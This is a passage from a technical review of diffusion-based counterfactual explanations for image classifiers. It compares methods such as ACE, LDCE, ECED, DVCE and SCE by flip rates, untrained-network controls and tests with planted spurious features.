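ACE flipped at least 95% of the classifier's predictions on faces (smile and age) and on driving scenes. Three pairs of ImageNet classes were harder. With an L2 distance, the flip rate for a ResNet-50 was 81% between zebras and sorrel horses, 95% between cheetahs and cougars, and 97% between Egyptian and Persian cats. With L1, which makes sparser changes, the rates were 47%, 77% and 85%.

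The search uses a shortened denoising schedule to save time. As a check, Jeanneret and colleagues processed the attacked faces with the full schedule. The flip rate for smiles fell from 99.8% to 93.4%, and the rate for age fell by about as much. They had expected some drop because of the change in schedule. But a clearly visible smile should remain under either schedule, so some of these flips probably depended on finer detail.

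They also tested their findings on real people. Many counterfactuals that changed "young" to "old" added a frown, so they photographed one person with and without a frown, and the classifier's prediction changed. Other counterfactuals suggested that the classifier used high, red cheeks as a sign of smiling. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up increased its confidence. These are single cases, but the classifier evidently responds to features that ACE had revealed.

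As with other generators, faint patterns that real photographs of the chosen class contain can still get through.

### Filtering by consensus

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (LDCE) runs a diffusion model on codes that an autoencoder computes from the image. Searching these codes by gradient steps alone produced only imperceptible changes. The changes were more meaningful when a diffusion model was run on the codes. LDCE also uses the diffusion model to select which of the classifier's gradients to use.

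The diffusion model can predict the noise with or without knowing the class. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two predictions acts as the gradient of an implicit classifier. At each location in the code, LDCE measures the angle between the target classifier's gradient and the implicit classifier's gradient. If the angle exceeds a limit of 45° to 55°, LDCE sets the target classifier's gradient at that location to zero.

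| Version, on 10,000 ImageNet images | Flip rate | sFID |
|---|---|---|
| No consensus filter | 98.4% | 27.1 |
| Filter, model conditioned on class labels | 83.1% | 19.3 |
| Filter, model conditioned on text | 84.4% | 26.5 |

The filter lowered the flip rate by about 15 percentage points. The drop may have come from removing adversarial guidance, as intended, or from removing guidance towards real features that the target classifier uses but the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class, and the flip rate can't be used to distinguish between the two.

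The researchers argue that setting the rejected gradients to zero means only the target classifier and the diffusion model's class-free prediction directly control the image. But choosing which gradients to keep also adds information. The text version uses Stable Diffusion, whose codes have four numbers at each location. A classifier gradient pointing in a random direction there would still fall within 50° of the implicit gradient, and so be kept, about 12% of the time. The kept gradients would have an average cosine of 0.79 with the implicit gradient.

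LDCE then scales the remaining gradients back up to a fixed length, so even a classifier with random gradients would push the image towards the diffusion model's depiction of the chosen class. A convincing picture of a dog is therefore weak evidence that the target classifier has learned what dogs look like.

LDCE has nevertheless found real faults. Its counterfactuals suggested that a ResNet-50 misclassifies young bald eagles because they lack the adults' white heads. The researchers checked this on 50 photographs from the internet, and the network got 88% of them wrong. They confirmed two similar faults, with error rates of 74% for painted wooden spoons and 48% for closed-toe sandals.

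### Pruning by region

ECED, the method in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, filters the gradient by location. The saliency method Score-CAM estimates how much each pixel of the original photograph matters to the target classifier's original prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1. ECED keeps the region that scores above 0.5. It then attacks the latent code through a noising and denoising pass, much as ACE attacks pixels, and sets the gradient to zero outside that region.

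The paper proves that the pruned gradient is always less than 90° from the full one. Their dot product equals the squared length of the part that remains, which is positive unless nothing remains. If the region holds a quarter of the gradient's squared length, the cosine is 0.5 and the angle is 60°. A small enough step still lowers the classifier's loss, but more steps are needed. The researchers hope these extra steps will build up visible changes inside the region.

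ECED flipped 98.5% to 100% of a standard ResNet-50's answers on the three pairs of ImageNet classes that ACE had used. In a test on 100 images, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made the changes sparser and lowered the flip rate from 100% to 95%.

The mask limits where the image changes but not what kind of change appears there, so a faint adversarial pattern can still appear on a cat's face if the face lies inside the region. The mask can also hide spurious features. The white-shark counterfactuals from the robust classifier added cage bars, but ECED would not direct changes to the water around the shark if that water had played no part in the original answer.

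ECED's diffusion model also receives a text prompt naming the chosen class, so it can add the long fur of a Persian cat even if the classifier does not respond to fur.

One of the scores for faces raises a further doubt. When ECED changed the apparent age of a face, a separate network detected a change in 0.84 attributes on average. The latent diffusion paper defines this average over all labelled attributes, which would include age. If ECED's figure follows that definition, the separate network detected no change in at least 16% of the faces. Other papers count only the attributes that should stay the same, and by that definition 0.84 is a good result.

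### Averaging over steps

Vaeth and colleagues keep the whole of the target classifier's gradient but smooth it over time. With g as the gradient at the current step, computed on the estimated clean image, the program updates a running average ν and uses it for guidance:

ν ← 0.99 · ν + 0.01 · g

Averaging the gradient over steps shrinks any part that varies randomly from step to step to about 7% of its usual size, but eventually leaves any constant part at full size. Because the average starts at zero, guidance is weak during the earliest steps, when the estimates of the clean image are worst.

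In the tests, the method generated new images from pure noise instead of altering existing ones. One data set shows three kinds of sports ball on a white background, and the aim was to generate baseballs. The classifier labelled 30% of the images generated without guidance as baseballs, and 91% of those generated with it. The same classifier guided the generation and labelled the images, so faint patterns could explain the increase. Such patterns cannot easily explain why the FID to real images of baseballs fell from 155 to 18.5. On CelebA, the smoothed guidance gave a slightly better FID to real photographs of women than guidance by the classifier trained on noise.

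The diffusion model had learned nothing about class labels, so the information about baseballs must have come from the standard classifier, whose gradients evidently contain something people can see. Augustin and colleagues got nearly unchanged photographs from a standard classifier, but their task was different. Here the program starts from pure noise and has to draw some ball, and the classifier only influences which kind. A counterfactual search starts from a finished photograph and penalises distance from it, so a faint pattern flips the answer with the least penalty. Smoothing wouldn't remove such a pattern if it stayed the same from step to step.

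### What decides which gradients survive

All five methods use a diffusion model but differ in what else shapes the guidance. The flip rates below are for standard ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. The tests of DVCE and LDCE covered many different classes, while those of ACE and ECED covered three pairs of classes.

| Method | What filters or supplements the classifier's gradient | Does the helper receive the chosen class? | Flip rate |
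|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | a robust classifier | yes | 84% |
| ACE | a denoiser | no | 47–97% |
| LDCE | a diffusion model's implicit classifier | yes | 83–84% |
| ECED | a saliency map of the target classifier | the map does not, but the diffusion model does | 98.5–100% |
| Smoothed guidance | an average over steps | no | not tested |

A helper model that receives the chosen class can add features of that class without the target classifier. If DVCE or LDCE turns a cat into a dog by lengthening its muzzle, the robust classifier or the diffusion model may have contributed the longer muzzle, so the picture alone does not show that the target classifier uses muzzles. With ACE or smoothed guidance, information about the chosen class can come only from the target classifier. A longer muzzle is then better evidence that the classifier uses muzzles, though a faint pattern may have caused part of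 the change in its prediction.

Helpers also differ in how they treat spurious features, such as the hospital's name that the earlier tumour classifier relies on. A diffusion model trained on text and images from the internet would not associate tumours with that hospital, so LDCE's filter would probably cancel the guidance that changes the name. ACE's denoiser would let the change through if it had learned to generate such names from the hospital's own scans. The filter that best matches general knowledge about tumours is therefore the most likely to hide this classifier's mistake.

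### Methods from 2026

Two newer methods from one group at the Technical University of Denmark rely on better estimates of the clean image and on masks computed from the target classifier. They use no robust classifier and give the generator no information about the chosen class.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the image at one intermediate noise level and changes it up to 15 times. After each change, a network trained for the purpose predicts the clean image in a single step. The classifier's gradients determine which region may change, and the search stops once the classifier gives the chosen class a probability of 85%.

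*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works on codes with a flow-matching model, which predicts the direction in which a noisy code should move to become clean. If the classifier's guidance partly opposes this direction, CLEAR weakens the opposing part and keeps the rest. It halves the opposing part when the cosine between the guidance and the model's direction is −0.25, and removes it when the cosine is −0.5 or lower. CLEAR doesn't weaken guidance at right angles to the model's direction, which could include adversarial patterns.

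The table gives results for adding or removing a smile on CelebA-HQ faces. ECED explained a different classifier from the others.

| Method | FID | sFID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, L1 distance | 3.2 | 20.2 | 95.0% |
| LDCE, text version | 13.6 | 25.8 | not reported |
| ECED | 7.6 | 24.9 | not reported |
| CLEAR | 2.2 | 17.4 | 99.6% |
| FiRe | 2.0 | 17.9 | 99.9% |

CLEAR and FiRe are also faster than earlier methods. FiRe took 6.4 minutes to make 1,000 counterfactuals for small face photographs, about a third as long as MaskDiME, a strong recent diffusion method.

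These scores are weak evidence that the new methods avoid adversarial changes. For smiles, CLEAR selects the most important 5% of the pixels, adds a margin and copies the rest of the photograph unchanged, which by itself improves both FID and sFID. When Zeng and colleagues removed early stopping from FiRe, the flip rate stayed at 99.9% but sFID worsened from 17.9 to 22.9. Part of FiRe's good sFID therefore comes from changing the image less, and an invisible attack would change it even less. FiRe's published examples do show changed mouths, and on chest X-rays it removed visible pacemakers that a classifier had used as a shortcut, but faint changes may also have contributed to the flips.

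Oueslati and colleagues avoid unreliable gradients by building the classifier into the diffusion model. At each step, part of the network predicts concepts that people can name, such as facial features, and the rest uses those concepts to remove noise. A user switches a concept on or off, and the model redraws the image to match. The built-in classifier learns from noised images, so it can guide every step directly. According to the paper, the method matches or improves on earlier methods' flip rates, and its counterfactuals stay closer to the original image. However, they explain this built-in classifier, not one that a hospital already uses.

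## Control experiments with swapped and untrained classifiers

When a second network helps to guide a diffusion model, the features in a counterfactual may come from that network instead of the target classifier. To measure how often this happens, a researcher can replace only the target classifier, keep the photograph, the chosen class and the generator the same, and compare the results.

### What a change of classifier should do

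If two classifiers rely on different features, their counterfactuals for the same photograph should differ. Joshi and colleagues made such a comparison with two hair-colour classifiers, and the counterfactuals for the one with more skewed training data apparently changed gender more often. The result of a swap is harder to interpret when the counterfactuals are similar, because two good classifiers may have learned the same features.

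An untrained network avoids this ambiguity because its weights are random and it has learned nothing about leopards or tumours. It still assigns every image to some class, and some change to the image will switch that class, but there is no reason to expect the change to look like anything recognisable. If the search returns a convincing leopard for an untrained network, some other part of the program must have produced it.

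*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) applies this reasoning to saliency maps, which mark the pixels that affected a classifier's output. For a linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a gradient-based explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. The paper replaces a network's weights with random ones, all at once or one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned.

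According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), an explanation can pass this test just because it contains random elements. Diffusion methods can have the same problem, because their random noise can make two runs with the same classifier produce different images. A difference between two classifiers' counterfactuals therefore means little unless it is larger than the difference between two such runs. It is safer to check whether the images made for an untrained network show the chosen class.

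### Seven networks and 92,400 images

In 2023, Väth and colleagues ran this check on the design of DVCE, a diffusion method by Augustin and colleagues. They used six trained ImageNet classifiers and one early image network, AlexNet, with random weights. For each network, they took 50 photographs from each of six classes, including cheetahs and burritos, and tried to turn every photograph into each of 11 other classes.

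They repeated this in four variants, with and without cone projection (which uses a robust classifier's gradient) and with and without giving the classifier an estimate of the clean image. This gave 92,400 images in total. The other classifiers then served as oracles.

The main results cover six pairs of similar classes, such as cheetah and leopard, so each result is based on 300 images. In the table, the classifiers always received the estimate of the clean image. The last two columns give the lowest and highest oracle target accuracy among the trained oracles.

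| Classifier explained | Accuracy on photographs | Target accuracy, with → without cone projection | Oracle target accuracy, with cone projection | Oracle target accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.9% | 84% → 84% | 66–76% | 65–76% |
| AlexNet | 63.3% | 99% → 98% | 32–43% | 3–10% |
| U-Net, trained on noised images | not reported | 99% → 95% | 36–57% | 5–30% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.8% | 95% → 83% | 28–54% | 1–20% |
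| Swin | 87.3% | 90% → 71% | 30–64% | 1–28% |
| SimCLR, features learned without labels | 74.2% | 45% → 57% | 7–20% | 1–3% |
| Untrained AlexNet | 0% | 0% → 0% | 14–23% | 0–4% |

With cone projection, ConvNeXt and Swin assign 90% to 95% of their own counterfactuals to the chosen class, but most oracles assign fewer than half of them to it. The robust ResNet-50 is the exception, with 66% to 76%. It is also the helper network for the other classifiers. Projecting its gradient onto a cone around that same gradient changes nothing, so its row shows the results when the helper guides the search alone.

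The results varied widely between the original classes. For ConvNeXt's counterfactuals with Swin as the oracle, the average was 54%, with a standard deviation of 23 points across classes. For the other 60 pairs, which include cheetah to volcano, ConvNeXt's target accuracy fell to 72% and the oracles' figures fell to between 12% and 23%. Väth and colleagues doubt that counterfactuals between such distant classes are useful.

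### Removing the helper

Without cone projection, oracle target accuracy fell by 26 to 39 percentage points for the four standard networks trained with labels, while their own target accuracy fell by at most 19 points. The classifiers' own gradients were therefore enough to flip most predictions, but other networks then rarely assigned the images to the chosen class.

The two most accurate networks still agreed on some images. ConvNeXt assigned 28% of Swin's images to the chosen class and Swin assigned 20% of ConvNeXt's, while the robust network assigned only 1% of each set to it. Faint patterns that transfer between standard networks would explain this, but the images could also contain real changes too small for the robust network to detect.

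With cone projection, the robust network both helped to make the images and served as an oracle for them. This is a weakness in the design because it should inflate the robust network's figures. But its figures were the lowest of any oracle's for each of the four standard networks trained with labels, so the overlap does not explain the main pattern. Leaving it out would raise the lower end of the range for each of those four networks by 6 to 12 points.

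### What appeared for the untrained network

None of the images made for the untrained network were valid, but the oracles put 14% to 23% of them in the chosen class. Without cone projection, that share fell to between 0% and 4%, so the helper must have produced nearly all of the recognisable changes. Väth and colleagues had predicted that no meaningful changes would appear, and call the result undesirable.

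The formula for cone projection explains this. When the two gradients are nearly at right angles, as they are for a random network, half the length of each step still lies along the helper's gradient. The diffusion model may largely remove the rest.

When SimCLR, a trained classifier, did not receive the estimate of the clean image, its results almost matched those of the untrained network, probably because its gradients on noised images were no more informative than random ones. None of its counterfactuals were valid, and the oracles put 14% to 24% of them in the chosen class.

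The untrained network also provides a baseline for the others:

| Oracle | Images made for ConvNeXt | Images made for the untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 28% | 21% |
| AlexNet | 36% | 23% |
| U-Net | 40% | 22% |
| Swin | 54% | 14% |

The robust oracle assigned ConvNeXt's counterfactuals to the chosen class only slightly more often than those of an untrained network. The gap is wider for the other oracles, which suggests that ConvNeXt did influence the images. This weakens the conclusion of *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* that the target classifier has little effect in DVCE. The gap is largest for Swin, but Swin is also the oracle most likely to respond to the same faint patterns as ConvNeXt.

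Scores for realism and closeness would not have revealed the problem. The untrained network's images had an average LPIPS distance of 0.26 from the originals, compared with 0.29 for ConvNeXt's. Even without cone projection the distance was 0.22, so most of the distance probably comes from adding and removing noise. The untrained network's FID was also within the range of the trained networks' scores.

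Väth and colleagues did not compare the images that two classifiers produced from the same photograph, so their averages cannot show whether the explanations for ConvNeXt and Swin, for example, were different. They could have made this comparison with the images they already had.

### Rejecting invalid images

As a simple fix, Väth and colleagues propose discarding every image that the target classifier does not put in the chosen class. This correctly removes all of the untrained network's images, but it would also remove more than half of SimCLR's.

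The rejection step changes little for the other standard networks, because 90% to 99% of their images are already valid. With AlexNet as the oracle, at least 59% of the images made for ConvNeXt were valid for ConvNeXt, but AlexNet did not classify them as the chosen class. The step keeps all of these images.

It also doesn't show which part of a change flipped the classifier's answer. An image in which the helper drew a longer muzzle passes even if a faint pattern alone flipped the answer. One could test this by removing the pattern and checking whether the longer muzzle still flips the answer.

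The step also doesn't guarantee that an untrained network will always produce nothing. The search happened to fail on this one, but a stronger search might flip a random network's answer while the helper adds a leopard's spots, and that image would also be valid.

### Two readings of the low oracle scores

Väth and colleagues attribute the low oracle scores to most of the classifiers relying on the wrong features, though the scores could also mean that the method fails to produce good explanations. They add that users should trust these classifiers less, even if they are accurate.

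The results for the robust network support this view, since the same method produced images for it that most oracles assigned to the chosen class. The results without cone projection also support it. In that variant, information about the chosen class can come only from the target classifier. For standard networks, the variant changed the target classifier's prediction, but other networks rarely assigned the resulting images to the chosen class.

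But the scores also change a great deal with the method's settings when the classifier stays the same, so they cannot be read directly as a property of the classifier. AlexNet's counterfactuals had an oracle target accuracy of 32% to 43% with cone projection and 3% to 10% without it. Withholding the estimate of the clean image cut ConvNeXt's own target accuracy from 95% to 37%.

The standard networks also appear to respond to visible features. ConvNeXt assigned 69% of the robust network's counterfactuals to the chosen class, and Swin assigned 66%. Some of these flips may come from patterns that transfer between networks, but the images also contain changes that people can see. Most likely, standard networks use visible and faint features together, as in the example with one strong and 400 weak features, and the search flips the answer through the faint ones because they require less change.

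The point at which guidance stops may add to this. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) found that in several diffusion methods the classifier stops guiding the image once its prediction flips, and attributes most failures to this. If a faint pattern flips the prediction early, the search ends before it reaches the visible features. The resulting image shows that the pattern was enough to flip the prediction, but it doesn't measure how much the classifier relies on visible features to label ordinary photographs.

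### Controls since 2023

No later study appears to have tested a visual counterfactual method on an untrained network. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations, and found five that propose randomising a model's weights. They list this test as plausible but unreported for explanations by example, the category that includes counterfactuals. Their review counts only new proposals, not later uses, so it could miss an experiment like the one by Väth and colleagues.

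More studies now use a second classifier as a judge, as in the non-adversarial rate of Bender and colleagues. This shows whether a change affects another network, but not which network produced the change.

In 2025, Vaeth and colleagues, from the same group as the 2023 study, compared faces generated with and without a standard classifier's guidance. The unguided faces show what the diffusion model produces by itself, which partially controls for the generator. With guidance, the classifier labelled more than 99% of the faces as women, and faces that would otherwise have been men's changed slightly. The study again evaluated the faces with the guiding classifier and used no independent oracles.

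*Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that a diffusion model guided by a standard classifier removed existing lesions from photographs of the retina, but the lesions it added to healthy retinas were hardly noticeable. The classifier may have better gradients for removing lesions than for adding them, or the diffusion model may tend to draw healthy retinas whatever the guidance. The missing control, a run with an untrained network, would help to decide between these explanations.

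Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to generators because the image may reflect the generator's tendencies as much as the classifier's decision. In their tests, a GAN turned varied brain scans and skin photographs into images that closely resembled one another. They suspect that the GAN had learned to make the same simple change to every image, but add that a shortcut in the classifier may have made this worse. They did not rerun the GAN with a different classifier, a test that could have separated the two causes.

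Their own method uses no generator. To explain why a classifier found no tumour in a scan, it works as follows:

1. Find the most similar scan in which the classifier did find a tumour.
2. Take the brightness values of the pixels that were decisive there. A separate program has already identified them by covering parts of the scan and checking whether the answer changed.
3. Move the pixels inside a small rectangle of the original scan towards those values, one step at a time, until the answer flips.
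4. If it does not flip, try a larger rectangle.

The better of two versions flipped the classifier's answer on 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin photographs, within fairly tight limits on the change. The method rules out a generator as the source of any apparent tumour, but it also does nothing to make the altered patch look like one. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want an audit to find cases where a meaningless patch makes the classifier answer "tumour".

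### Counterfactuals made without a classifier

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) uses no classifier. It starts from two sets of brain scans, one healthy and one with tumours. A GAN's encoder turns each scan into a code, and another network splits the code into a common part c, which both sets share, and a salient part s, found only in the scans with tumours.

Training requires that the two parts, c and s, together reproduce the scan. It also penalises the network if a second network can tell from c which set a scan came from, or if a third can predict s from c. The program adds a tumour to a healthy scan by combining that scan's c with the s of another patient's scan, and removes a tumour by dropping s.

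He and Gori used a classifier only afterwards, to count how many images changed class. They compared the results with three diffusion methods that use a classifier's gradients:

| Method | Flip rate, adding tumours | Flip rate, removing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 97.7% | 89.5% |
| DiME | 94.7% | 74.1% |
| FastDiME | 90.5% | 69.6% |
| He and Gori, no classifier | 95.3% | 91.4% |

A method that never uses the classifier can match or beat methods that do. Such a method would produce the same images for a different classifier or an untrained one. Any reasonably accurate classifier should change its prediction when a realistic tumour appears, so a high flip rate is not evidence that the images explain one classifier in particular.

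An explanation of a classifier should reveal its biases, but He and Gori present this independence as an advantage because it prevents those biases from distorting the images. If most of the tumour scans carry one hospital's name, the name could end up in s because it differs between the two sets. The counterfactual would then add both a tumour and the name, whether the classifier used one, both or neither. He and Gori also acknowledge that such data do not determine a unique split without strong assumptions. In their test, a simple classifier could still tell healthy scans from tumour scans 58% of the time using only the common part, where 50% would be ideal.

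*CounterFlow* lies between these images and ordinary counterfactuals. It trains a network to turn images of one class into similar images of another. The target classifier sorts the training images into classes and contributes one term to the training loss, but the trained network makes counterfactuals without it. Two accurate classifiers would sort most images the same way, so their explanations could differ only because of that loss term and the images on which they disagree. Swapping the classifiers and retraining would show how large the difference is.

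Images made without a classifier show how two classes differ in the data, and they can also be useful as test inputs. A researcher can give the same altered scans to several classifiers and see which classifiers' predictions change. Yeats and colleagues used their classifier-free images this way to compare robust and standard classifiers.

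## Tests with features planted in the data

Swapping classifiers can show that a counterfactual depends on the classifier, but not that it changes the features the classifier uses. Checking that requires knowing those features in advance, which is rarely possible with natural images. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) calls this the core challenge in validating methods that interpret models. One solution is to plant a conspicuous feature that correlates with the class in the training data, train a classifier on that data, and check whether the counterfactuals change the planted feature.

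### What planting makes known

A planted feature is usually a spurious feature whose appearance and link to the class the researcher controls. Outlining the object in a real photograph can't replace planting a feature, because the outline doesn't reliably show what the classifier used. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a bird classifier, for example, may also use the background.

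A classifier may ignore a planted feature, so the researcher has to change the feature and see whether the prediction changes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes artificial birds built from parts such as beaks and wings. Changing one part at a time shows how much each part matters to a given classifier.

Measuring accuracy on images with rare combinations of class and planted feature is a quicker check. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on images in which a planted feature almost always agreed with the class. They then measured accuracy on each of the four combinations of class and planted feature, and averaged the results. A classifier that used only the planted feature would be right on the two common combinations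 and wrong on the two rare ones, for an average of 50%. Their classifiers averaged 51.1% on images of squares, 51.3% on faces and 55.3% on tissue slides. Guessing would also average 50%, so a classifier must do well on the common combinations before a low average suggests that it relies on the planted feature.

### Squares, faces and tissue slides

Bender and colleagues used three data sets of this kind in their 2025 paper on the design of visual counterfactuals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes later versions of the data sets in more detail.

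- **Squares.** Each image has 64 × 64 pixels and shows a small red square at a random position. The class depends on whether the square is dark or bright. In the training data, the brightness of the background goes with the class too, and the background covers far more pixels.
- **Tagged faces.** The task is to recognise smiling in CelebA photographs, and a copyright tag in the bottom right corner goes with smiling. In the later versions every photograph has a tag, and the tag is more opaque on most of the smiling faces.
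- **Tissue slides.** The task is to recognise breast cancer in microscope images from the Camelyon17 collection. The cancerous samples come from one hospital and the healthy ones from another. One hospital's images are pinkish and the other's more purple.

For the tissue slides, the researchers selected images instead of altering them. This let them control how often each hospital appeared with each diagnosis, but not which hospital-specific features the classifier learned. They also could not identify the hospital directly from the pixels, as they could measure the brightness of a background. They trained an oracle on the full collection, where hospital and diagnosis are not linked in this way, and used its outputs to measure both.

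### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

The method they tested was SCE, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, which searches with the gradients of a smoothed copy of the target classifier.

Averaging the gradient over all nearby images would be too slow, so the program trains a second network, f̂, to imitate the target classifier f. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, a follow-up that uses large pretrained generators, give the training loss as

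difference between the outputs of f̂ and f + λ₁ · MixUp loss + λ₂ · label-smoothing loss + λ₃ · adversarial loss

MixUp blends two training images and uses the same blend of their labels as the target, which encourages the score to change evenly between the two images. Label smoothing replaces a target of 100% for one class with a slightly lower one, which discourages extreme scores. The adversarial loss is the one used in adversarial training. The copy also uses activation functions that, unlike the usual ones, have no flat stretches where the gradient is zero.

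The search for counterfactuals of an image x then runs as follows:

1. Start with z = x. Add noise to z, remove it with a diffusion model, and compute the copy's score for the result.
2. Pass the gradient back through the denoising steps d and move z against it: z ← z − γ · ∇(f̂ ∘ d ∘ … ∘ d)(z + ε), where ε is the noise and γ the step size.
3. Apply the lock, which blocks directions of change that an earlier counterfactual for the same image has already used.
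4. Apply a mask that restores parts of the original image, so that only a limited area differs.
5. Repeat until the score of the target classifier f, not the copy, has passed a chosen threshold.
6. Start again from x for the next counterfactual. In the experiments SCE made one or two per image.

At the end, the program groups similar changes across the data set and ranks the groups by the size of their average change. ACE also uses a denoiser and a mask, but it applies the mask only once, after the search, so restoring part of the image can undo the flip.

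The lock can bring out a second feature. For a classifier of blond hair, one counterfactual changed the hair colour and another changed features associated with the person's sex. But the lock forces the second image to differ from the first even if the classifier has no second important feature. For a classifier of smiling, one counterfactual covered the smile with heavy make-up and the other outlined the face in black without touching the smile. Bender and colleagues present these as two ways of reducing the smile, but a black outline is not an ordinary sign of a serious face.

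### Flips that a second copy confirms

The main comparison uses the non-adversarial rate, the share of flips that also occur in another copy of the target classifier. Each table cell gives the flip rate, then the non-adversarial rate. The classifier is a ResNet-18 in every row except the one for the vision transformer.

| Data | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, no tag | 99% / 98.0% | 100% / 91.0% | 100% / 78.0% | 81% / 92.6% |
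| Blond hair | 51% / 80.4% | 92% / 64.1% | 75% / 52.3% | 91% / 97.8% |
| Smiling, with tag | 34% / 55.9% | 88.5% / 12.4% | 57.5% / 14.8% | 94% / 100% |
| Smiling, with tag, vision transformer | 59% / 54.6% | 90% / 15.6% | 75% / 10.7% | 66.5% / 63.9% |
| Squares | 3.4% / 100% | 31.9% / 28.4% | 24% / 36.7% | 100% / 96.1% |
| Tissue slides | 56.5% / 29.2% | 93% / 44.6% | 77.5% / 60.0% | 53% / 100% |

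The contrast is greatest for tagged faces with the ResNet-18, where the copy confirmed all of SCE's flips but only about one in eight of DiME's. ACE's 100% on squares means little because ACE flipped only 3.4% of the images.

Counting confirmed flips as a share of all attempts changes some of the rankings. On faces without a tag, SCE comes last, succeeding on 75% of the images, compared with 97% for ACE, 91% for DiME and 78% for FastDiME. On tissue slides SCE leads, but only with 53% against 46.5% for FastDiME. The figures for tissue slides also vary between studies. When Zeid and Bender reran the older methods, FastDiME's non-adversarial rate was 36% instead of 60%, while SCE's was still 95%.

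A method can have a low rate even if its changes are visible and meaningful. Suppose the target classifier switches from "smiling" to "not smiling" when the tag's opacity drops below 0.50, and the copy switches at 0.47. If a search lowers the opacity to 0.49, it has changed the planted feature, but the copy still predicts "smiling", so the flip is not confirmed. Methods that stop just past the boundary will lose more flips this way than methods that go further. In a later test by Bender, Delzer and colleagues, ACE's counterfactuals were about as useful as SCE's for repairing a classifier of tagged faces, which would be surprising if ACE's had mostly missed the tag.

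### The dominant-feature rate

Because the features are known, Bender and colleagues can also ask whether a counterfactual changes the right one. They identify the dominant feature, for example the one that covers more pixels, and calculate

dominant-feature rate = R_actual / R_true

R_true is how often this feature outweighs its competitor, and R_actual is how often it changes in the counterfactuals. If the background decided 90% of the classifier's answers and changed in 45% of the counterfactuals, the rate would be 50%. The ideal rate is 100%. The rate can exceed 100%, which means that the method changes the feature more often than the classifier's behaviour warrants.

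| Data | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, with tag | 70.0% | 74.7% | 86.6% | 81.7% |
| Smiling, with tag, vision transformer | 100% | 87.5% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Squares | 36.7% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 103.9% |
| Tissue slides | 12.8% | 2.1% | 64.5% | 64.8% |

The result for squares is the clearest evidence in the study because it needs no oracle. DiME flipped the classifier's decision on 32% of these images, but the background was never the main feature it changed. Its images would therefore mislead someone who wanted to know what the classifier relies on most.

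On tagged faces, FastDiME scored higher than SCE, although the copy confirmed only 14.8% of FastDiME's flips. The two measures of faithfulness rank the two methods differently. They also give conflicting results for SCE on tissue slides, where the copy confirmed every flip but the dominant-feature rate was only 65%.

### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of SCE matter, the researchers removed each in turn and repeated the test on squares.

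| Version | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant-feature rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 96.1% | 103.9% |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 55.1% |
| Without the smooth copy | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Without the mask and distance penalty | 100% | 93.6% | 25.8% |
| Without the lock | 98.0% | 89.0% | 90.5% |

Without the diffusion model, the search still used the smooth copy's gradients, but more than half of its flips failed on the other copy. Smooth gradients alone therefore did not prevent adversarial changes.

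Without the smooth copy, the search flipped the answer only 2% of the time, which is too few flips to show whether smoothing makes changes less adversarial. The low rate shows that the search got stuck. ACE's result fits this, since ACE has no smoothing and flipped only 3.4% of the squares.

Removing the mask and the distance penalty left the non-adversarial rate almost unchanged but cut the dominant-feature rate to a quarter. The second copy still confirmed the flips, but the search now mostly failed to single out the background. Explanations can therefore point to the wrong feature even when the non-adversarial rate is high, and detecting this required a planted feature.

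### What smoothing removes

Suppose a score depends on a single input as x + 0.02 · sin(100x). The sine term never changes the score by more than 0.02, but it makes the gradient 1 + 2 · cos(100x), which swings between −1 and 3. A search that follows this gradient gets stuck in the first dip. Averaging the gradient over one period of the sine, about 0.063, gives exactly 1, so the search can proceed.

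However, averaging does not help with the linear classifier that has one strong and 400 weak features. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the average still includes every weak feature at full strength. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2026), which applies the same approach to molecules, requires that most realistic inputs near a counterfactual also receive the new class. This rules out flips that occur only in small pockets, but a linear classifier has no such pockets. A search that lowers all 401 features slightly and goes a little past the boundary meets the requirement, because the inputs around its endpoint all receive the new class.

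SCE's adversarial loss can suppress the weak features. If it removes them from the copy completely, the search changes only the strong feature, and a second copy trained the same way confirms the flip. The non-adversarial rate is then 100%, even though the explanation leaves out the weak features.

SCE therefore gets robustness from outside the target classifier, much as DVCE gets it from a robust helper. The copy is closer to the target than DVCE's helper is, because it learns to imitate the target's outputs. But the other three terms in Zeid and Bender's loss use class labels, so the copy could also learn features of the class that the target does not use.

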